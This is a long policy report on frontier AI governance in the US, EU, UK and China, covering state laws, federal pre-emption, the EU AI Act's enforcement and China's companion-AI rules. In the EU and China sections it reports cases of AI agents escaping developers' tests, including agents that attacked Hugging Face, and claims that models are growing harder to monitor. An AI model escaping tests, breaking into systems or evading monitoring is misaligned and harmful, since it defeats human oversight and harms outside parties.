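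The November rule came out days after Huang resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Commerce Department, which faced accusations of overlooking smuggling, issued it. This doesn't prove that Nvidia captured the department, but Trump was not a detached regulator of the company's exports, because he had negotiated with its board about its chief executive.

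### What the states require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The deadline is 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent danger, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (Recording Law, *California AI Laws and Regulation*, 2026). The law also protects employees who raise concerns (Nolan, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, 2025). Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026.

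Under SB 53, the state can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks the framework it has published, but the developer decides what that framework promises. A developer that writes a weak framework, or weakens a strong one and publishes its reasons, may still comply fully. A million-dollar penalty is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a single model, so the law probably works more through publicity and whistleblowers than through fear of fines.

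New York's RAISE Act also applies to the largest developers. It requires them to publish safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has enacted its own frontier AI law, SB 315.

California added two laws on outside inspection of AI on 9 September 2026. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organisations", private bodies with the expertise to assess an AI system's risks. A state agency must set up the process for choosing and overseeing them by 1 January 2028. The law takes effect a year earlier. It binds the agency and the verifiers, but the scheme is voluntary for developers, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, so a developer that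 never asks for an assessment faces no penalty. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

The legislature weakened SB 813 before passing it. Under an early version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. That presumption would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have let a private body's certificate make it harder for victims to sue. Without it, developers have little to gain from an assessment except reputation. In 2026, before the two laws passed, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that California had never required independent AI audits. A voluntary scheme and a register of auditors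 do not obviously change that.

### The fight over pre-emption

The technology industry came closest to winning pre-emption from Congress in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with an existing federal law. The Federal Trade Commission offered an argument for such cases in July 2026, when it sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override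 conflicting state laws like Colorado's.

xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which regulated AI used in important decisions about people. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), complained that the new version drops important safety and testing duties. The suits may have contributed to the change, and if so the administration got much of what it wanted without winning a case.

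In October the Justice Department merged the litigation task force into a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, which also coordinates criminal cases involving AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that the new body took over the old one's cases and staff, so the campaign against state laws continues.

The best argument for pre-emption is that a model is a national product. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says that states define AI differently and sometimes impose conflicting duties, such as verifying users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. Small firms may leave a state because they cannot afford to comply. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that pre-emption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband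 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, argues that states acted because Congress did not. States can try different rules, he says, and Congress can copy what works. He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he objects to freezing state law for three years, as one federal proposal would, and called that period "a lifetime in AI" at a debate in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

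Schruers's examples are more persuasive for consumer services than for frontier safety. The California and New York laws cover only a handful of companies, all of which can afford lawyers, and the laws require similar documents. Fiefia's concession matters more, because a national rule makes sense if a dangerous model threatens every state. But this justifies removing state laws only once that rule exists, since removing them first would leave the companies' own frameworks as the main protection.

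The bill closest to a compromise is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and requires incident reports and independent audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the June draft. The version Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would not affect general laws or protections for children.

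After the November elections, Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor, which would let states enforce laws that protect the public more than federal law does. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could require a report within 72 hours, which a ceiling would prevent. Companies would still face different rules in different states, and somebody would have to decide which of two dissimilar laws is "more protective". Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the beginning of December, and no federal statute yet displaces the states' frontier laws.

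### Counting votes in Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* gives them 56 of 100 Senate seats and 260 of 435 House seats after a recount in Minnesota on 3 December. Two Louisiana seats were due for runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans were favoured in both. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

A bill needs a simple majority in each house. In the Senate, opponents can block most bills by refusing to end debate (a filibuster) unless 60 senators vote to end it. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can still pass it by a two-thirds vote in each house.

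| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None; 42 Democrats can defect |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

A veto is harder to override in the Senate than in the House. If every Democrat voted to override, the Senate would still need 11 Republicans, a quarter of the party's members there, and the House would need 30, about one in six. Each Democrat who voted against the bill would raise the number of Republicans needed in that chamber by one.

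Winning over four Republican senators seems feasible. Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have both pushed for action on AI, and Wiblin thinks a good AI bill could probably get 60 votes. Winning over the eleven needed to override a veto is much more doubtful. The 99–1 vote of 2025 shows that many Republican senators will defend state laws, but they did not have to override a president to do it. Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though the Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports that he later softened this for healthcare. Wiblin expects a bill that could win 67 senators today to be too weak to be much use.

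Congress can also attach AI rules to a bill that the president needs. It usually chooses the annual defence bill, and leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the 2027 bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them, so a later Commerce Secretary could not reverse what the November rule aims to do. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the House had already passed a separate bill on remote access. The president can still veto a must-pass bill, as Trump did with the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him.

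Some measures may be popular enough to survive a veto on their own. Wiblin suggests a duty to protect model weights from Chinese theft, stronger action against chip smuggling, and perhaps protection for whistleblowers. The Senate can also refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI it rejects. Committees can demand documents and question executives under oath without the president's signature. Hearings could establish, for example, what tests a company ran and did not publish, though they cannot make the company run better ones.

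Several pending bills would give the executive branch the clear authority it lacked in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain disasters. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The president can dismiss both secretaries at any time, so a president who opposed an emergency order could probably prevent it.

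### Sunstein's commission

In September 2026, Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, proposed a different decision-maker, a five-member commission with a chair. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, argues that a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view than a single head. The commission could investigate companies, require regular reports, write binding rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review most of its actions. It might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation, with a secret version if necessary.

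He leaves open whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should pay for it. Industry funding would spare the commission an annual fight over its budget, but a regulator that depends on fees from a few large companies may hesitate to shut one of them down.

Sunstein would like the commission to be independent, to shield its decisions from political pressure. In American law this usually means that the president can remove members only "for cause", such as neglect of duty, and not over a disagreement. The Supreme Court has recently rejected most protections of this kind, on the theory that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to control those who exercise it. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, is the main exception. Sunstein therefore thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could make an AI commission independent.

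He answers that the president might publicly promise to respect "for cause" protection anyway. No court would enforce the promise, but breaking it would hurt the president politically. That political damage is hard to count on, because it would be smallest when the public was not paying attention, and a new president would not have made the promise.

However, the proposal does not depend entirely on the commission's independence. A commission created by statute would keep its legal powers when the presidency changed hands, whereas Biden's reporting duty ended with one signature. Abolishing the commission would take another act of Congress, though a hostile president could still fire its members, leave their seats empty or appoint people who declined to enforce the rules. Creating it would require the four Republican senators, and either Trump's signature or seven more senators to override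 his veto.

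## The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union already has a regulator with much of the power that Sunstein would give his commission. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has been able to demand documents from frontier developers, test their models and restrict sales. The Commission can also fine them. The United Kingdom has a well-regarded testing institute, but developers show it their models under voluntary agreements.

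### The 10²⁵ threshold

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats general-purpose models, including frontier AI, separately from AI built for sensitive uses such as hiring. Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Each developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

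Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU, have further duties. They must test these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and sabotage. These duties apply even if a developer publishes a model's weights.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. A developer whose model passes the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that the model is not dangerous, though the Commission may disagree. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of models above it, based on factors such as its number of users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific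 Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A small model distilled from a large one could therefore qualify, but someone would have to notice it first because no automatic trigger would flag it.

### Who does what

| Body | Members | Role | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission officials | Supervises developers of general-purpose models | Decides, on the Commission's authority |
| AI Board | One representative of each member state | Coordinates national authorities and advises the Commission | Advises |
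| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | Advises on general-purpose models and their risks | Advises, and can issue a formal alert |
| Advisory Forum | 174 members from industry, universities and civil society | Advises on standards and on applying the Act | Advises |

Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act but cannot act in its place. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sees this as an improvement on European privacy law, which authorities in 27 countries enforce unevenly.

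Member states have little control. Their representatives on the AI Board compare experience and hear reports from the Commission, and in November 2026 they endorsed rules under which they will elect their own chair for a two-year term (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026)). The Advisory Forum is larger and has a more varied membership. The Commission chose its members from more than 700 applicants, according to La Tecnica della Scuola's *AI Scientific Panel e Advisory Forum dell'Unione Europea*. In November the members elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

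The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026. Members serve renewable two-year terms and may not have a job or contract with an AI developer that could affect their independence. At least four fifths must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein.

### How a qualified alert works

Unlike most advisers, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which the office must answer with a decision. *Article 90* of the AI Act allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground covers small but capable models that fall below the compute threshold.

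The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Panel members can start work on an alert whenever they choose, without a request from the AI Office. If at least three of them ask, the panel's chair may have a hearing organised to gather evidence.
2. If they need a developer's internal documents for their work, they must ask for them through the AI Office. At least a third of the panel, 20 members if all seats are full, must support the request. The office can refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate.
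3. A majority of all members, 31 out of 60, must vote for the alert. It has to state the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the developer.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it.
5. The office either closes the alert or uses its powers against the developer. Before it uses them it must inform the AI Board, but it does not need the Board's consent. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures.

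The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model or require changes to it. For an evaluation, it can appoint experts from the panel and require access to the model, including its source code. Christoph describes an optional "structured dialogue" in which a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the case. In the most serious cases, it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

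Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks. The experts may suspect this from published tests but lack the developer's own results. A request for those results fails if only 15 experts support it, and an alert based on the public evidence fails if only 30 vote for it. Even if 31 vote for the alert, the AI Office may decide that the evidence is too weak and close the case.

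The panel can thus force a decision but not a particular answer. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses to request documents, but not when it closes an alert. A short public explanation, with trade secrets removed, would make it harder to quietly dismiss a well-founded warning.

The panel also depends on the Commission, which it may need to pressure. The Commission selects the panel's members and appoints its chair on the panel's recommendation, and the AI Office helps run its secretariat. Experts are paid for assignments that the office requests, but not for work on an alert of their own. These arrangements make an unwelcome alert more work than ordinary advice, though they do not make the experts obedient.

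So far, the scientific panel's visible influence has come through ordinary advice. After a special meeting on 9 October 2026, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission described this contribution in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November, and did not mention a qualified alert.

### From ethics guidelines to law

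An earlier group of experts influenced the AI Act without any formal powers. In June 2018 the Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, were voluntary and listed seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and fairness.

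Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, called the result "ethics washing" in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He meant that industry was using a debate about ethics to postpone real regulation. By his count, the group had only four ethicists. He had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Industry members objected, he wrote, and the final text called these uses "critical concerns" instead.

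But the group did not present its guidelines as a replacement for law, and Metzinger himself thought them the best in the world. In June 2019 the group also recommended a ban on large-scale scoring of individuals. The Commission then built on the seven requirements in its 2020 white paper and its 2021 proposal for the Act. The final law cites the guidelines in its preamble, bans social scoring, and requires makers of "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, to provide for human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

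Metzinger was therefore wrong if he expected the guidelines to prevent regulation. His point about what was lost was stronger, because the Act excludes military AI and so leaves out his red line on autonomous weapons. The expert group can't take all the credit for the rest of the Act, since legislators also drew on European product-safety law and on years of lobbying from every side.

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The Commission's reason was that the technical standards companies need to prove compliance were not ready. The duties will therefore take effect more than eight years after the guidelines they grew out of. The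 Omnibus also added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. It did not change the timetable for supervising frontier developers.

### Writing the Code of Practice

The expert group finished its guidelines before ChatGPT existed, and the Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of such models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The compromise put short, general duties in the law and left the details to a code of practice.

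Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders, joined the drafting in September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, collected comments on each, and delivered the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

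Companies complained that the drafts went beyond the Act, for instance by asking for outside tests of their models. Civil society groups complained that the third draft made it optional to assess many risks to fundamental rights. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the drafters were neglecting the public's access to reliable information. Two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that the large developers had their own workshops with the chairs while most other participants were limited to written comments and brief interventions.

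That last complaint is the most serious, since access to the people drafting the Code matters more than being one of a thousand participants. However, the drafters needed to know what developers could do, and the final Code still requires more than many developers wanted. Its safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires developers to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. It also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions. The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

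Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, and Christoph notes that the Commission has told companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information.

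Some of the Code's drafters now also sit on the panel. CorCom's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung among the members, and all three led parts of the work on the Code. They know what the text was meant to achieve, but they may be slower than outsiders to conclude that it is inadequate.

### The first months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the AI Office could not penalize violations. The Commission can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum fine for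 Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion, thousands of times California's maximum for a single violation.

On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. A request does not imply that a company has broken the law.

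The Commission followed up in October by asking OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from tests, including the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. It asked about every such escape, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

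Any such case would begin with a dispute over whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the escaped models. But a Commission official told the press that the exemption holds during the test and the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

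The official's reading makes sense as policy, because an attack harms its victim whether or not the model was on sale. It is less certain as law. Hugging Face was not a customer for the escaped agents, and a court may doubt that breaking into a company's systems counts as placing a product on the market. If the companies win, EU supervision will have the same gap before a model's release as their own safety frameworks.

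### Whether the Commission is the right body

The Commission has better democratic credentials than the companies. An elected parliament and the governments of the member states passed the AI Act, and courts can review how the Commission applies it. Any developer that wants European customers must comply with the Act, wherever it trains its models.

Its weakest point is expertise. Christoph says the unit that oversees the most dangerous models is small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators is even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should learn to verify those declarations. The Commission has begun to respond and, according to etailment's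 *EU-Kommission* (2026), is building secure environments where it can test models itself.

The Commission's independence is more complicated. It earns nothing from any model, but it also promotes European AI and is mobilising around €30 billion for computing centres. When EU leaders held their first long discussion of AI in November, they heard from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and from the head of Mistral, a company the AI Office supervises (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*). The Commission also faces pressure from President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. If it fears a trade dispute, it may hesitate to fine OpenAI.

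The Commission's record under another law suggests that it will act, though slowly. It opened a case against the social network X within months of gaining new powers over large platforms in August 2023, but did not impose its first fine under that law until December 2025. Several generations of frontier models could appear in that time, which makes the power to require changes more useful than the power to fine.

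### Britain's institute without a statute

The UK AI Security Institute has the senior technical staff that the EU's AI Office lacks, including researchers hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit on AI safety, and renamed it in 2025. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, try to defeat their safeguards and publish some of the results. The institute is part of the science ministry and is not a regulator.

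Developers give the institute access voluntarily, and they can set conditions on what it sees and when. If its testers find a serious flaw in an unreleased model, they can tell the developer and warn ministers, but they cannot delay the release, fine the company or require a fix. Ministers have no special power over frontier models either. A regulator such as Ofcom, which oversees online safety, can act only if the problem falls within its field.

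The institute's findings can still change a product. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some had led to technical fixes. One advantage of cooperation is that a company may be more willing to show unfinished work to a partner than to an authority that could fine it over the findings. But OpenAI decided which reports to act on and whether the fixes were good enough for release.

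Cooperation works best when a company wants to fix the problem anyway. It offers little protection if the company disputes the finding, is racing a competitor or never lets the testers in. In an open letter in August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise to be open about safety testing when it released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no law required Google to keep that promise.

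The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won, but Britain still has no law specifically on frontier AI. On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee can question ministers and publish its conclusions, but it cannot make the government introduce a bill.

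A broad bill of that kind would take years and might never cover frontier models in much detail. A shorter bill could give the institute the right to test the most capable models before release and let a separate regulator act on the results. This separation would preserve some of the trust between the institute's researchers and the companies, though developers would probably share less if a test result could stop a launch. Developers could also threaten to release their models later in Britain, or not at all, and that threat is more credible against one country than against the EU's 27.

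## China: party leadership, ministries and expert drafters

China requires companies to assess a chatbot's safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the public, whereas Britain relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing. Since 2021 the CAC and other ministries have issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and, most recently, AI companions.

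Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, worked backwards from the text of China's first two AI regulations. He found that President Xi Jinping and other leaders gave general direction, while mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies supplied much of the content. The process was less top-down than many people abroad assume.

### Who directs and who drafts

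The Communist Party has authority over the government. Xi Jinping leads the party and chairs its commission on cyberspace, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also serves as that commission's office. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns party priorities into national plans, such as the "AI+" plan of August 2025 for spreading AI through the economy. The National People's Congress passes statutes, but most AI rules are ministerial regulations that don't need its vote.

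The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads the regulation of AI services for the public. Other ministries sign rules that affect their fields, including the industry ministry, the police ministry, the market regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy. The foreign ministry handles diplomacy, including China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

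Much of the practical detail comes from a standards committee called TC260, whose members include companies, universities and research institutes. The 2023 rules on generative AI required developers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" but did not specify how to measure this. In February 2024, TC260 told developers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to 90% of them. A model also has to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

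### How the rules on AI companions changed

The rules on "human-like" AI, in force since 15 July 2026, show how Chinese AI policy moves from idea to enforcement. Chinese policy experts often discussed the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot character, according to Singer and Sheehan (2026), *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. In September 2025, the second edition of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document, listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk. China also had long experience limiting children's video gaming.

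The CAC published draft rules on human-like AI interaction services on 27 December 2025 and, according to its consultation notice, took comments by email and post until 25 January 2026. It issued the final text on 10 April with four other bodies. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists them as the planning commission, the industry and police ministries and the market regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) compares the two versions and translates the final one.

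| Issue | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally | Only "continuous" emotional interaction, which normally leaves out customer service, study aids and work assistants |
| A user talks of suicide | A human must take over the conversation | The provider must offer help and alert a guardian or emergency contact |
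| Training on users' conversations | Only with each user's separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Children | A guardian must approve companionship services | No virtual relatives or partners for minors; a guardian must approve other human-like services for under-14s |
| Older users | No imitation of the user's relatives | No such ban |
| Penalties | Mainly warnings and orders to correct | Also suspension of services, and fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

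It is hard to say who caused these changes. Jeremy Daum, an American scholar of Chinese law, had warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. The CAC dropped the human takeover requirement, but companies also had a reason to oppose it, because they would have needed staff on call for every user in danger.

Singer and Sheehan predicted in February that regulators would soften the consent rule, because almost all Chinese AI companies train their models on users' conversations. Regulators did soften it, which suggests that officials worried about competitiveness but doesn't show that any particular company persuaded them.

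Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and TC260 member, had proposed counting a conversation as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the AI was actively recognising emotions, the results affected its answers, and it showed a "structured empathetic style". The final regulation instead narrowed the scope by the duration and type of service. Hong's test may still influence the accompanying technical standard, for which TC260 had already invited submissions.

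The consultation did not only weaken the draft, since the ban on virtual partners for minors went against the companies' commercial interests. Foreign law may also have contributed. California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025 that requires a reminder to take a break after three hours, while the Chinese rules require one after two hours.

### Registration and enforcement

A provider must send a security assessment to the provincial office of the CAC when it launches or substantially changes a companion service, and again if the service passes 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The provider also files its algorithm in a national registry that dates from the rules on recommendation algorithms. App stores have to check the assessment and the filing, so it is hard for a company to skip them. Provincial officials review the reports every year and can inspect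 the company.

Generative AI services that could influence public opinion go through a similar procedure before launch. The CAC had registered 302 of them by the end of 2024. Most of the published tests concern illegal content, data and discrimination, so registration is poor evidence that a model cannot help someone build a weapon. The 2023 rules also exempt research and internal use. If an agent escaped from a Chinese developer's tests, as one did from OpenAI's in July, the escape might break cybersecurity law, but the developer would not have had to register the agent first.

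The companion rules had their largest visible effect before anyone could be fined under them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent announced that they would suspend the custom characters in their chatbots, according to The Straits Times' *‘Like my lover’: Chinese users bid farewell to AI companions*. The Indian Express' *Why AI ‘girlfriends’, virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China* adds that NetEase Cloud Music decided to close its companion app. The rules still let adults have virtual partners if the service does not encourage dependence, but the companies may have found it easier to remove the feature than to prove that they met this condition. The authorities' power to suspend a service is a more likely reason for their caution than a $30,000 fine, which would hardly have worried them.

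Scholars remained involved after the text was final. In a university journal, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin criticised the rules for defining vulnerable users too simply, and proposed that regulators also consider a user's mental condition. Xin Yanyan, interviewed in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), praised the rules' principles but said regulators still had to settle how far a platform should intervene in its users' lives. The CAC published a supportive commentary by another academic. Because officials use scholars to explain policy as well as to shape it, a scholar's praise is weak evidence that the policy followed that scholar's advice.

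### Committees, laboratories and draft laws

The science ministry appointed a national expert committee on AI governance in 2019, led by the Tsinghua University policy scholar Xue Lan. The committee published eight principles that year and ethical norms in 2021. In April 2026, ten government departments issued measures on ethics reviews for AI. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes these measures as turning abstract principles into procedures that others can check. The committee deserves some credit for this, but ministries had already issued general rules on research ethics in 2023.

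Academics have had less success with a comprehensive AI law. The State Council put one on its legislative plan in 2023, and that August a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law. It would have created a national AI office and required licences for activities on a "negative list". A second group, including the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, published its own draft in March 2024. The State Council's 2025 plan no longer listed an AI law. In its 2026 plan, the State Council promises to speed up "comprehensive legislation", but none of the 14 bills scheduled for submission is about AI (National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026)). Legislators have instead added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law, in a revision that took effect on 1 January 2026 (Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026)).

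State-backed laboratories offer technical advice. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety research group, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It proposed "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The laboratory also builds models, so it knows the technology well but has a stake in how it is governed.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It links existing bodies such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai laboratory. It can speak for Chinese researchers abroad and advise officials at home, but it has no legal power to make companies submit models for testing.

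In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance with close ties to the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and study frontier risks. These commitments are less specific than OpenAI's or Anthropic's frameworks because they do not name any dangerous ability that would require a company to stop. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16 developers that first signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024.

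### Frontier risk in official documents

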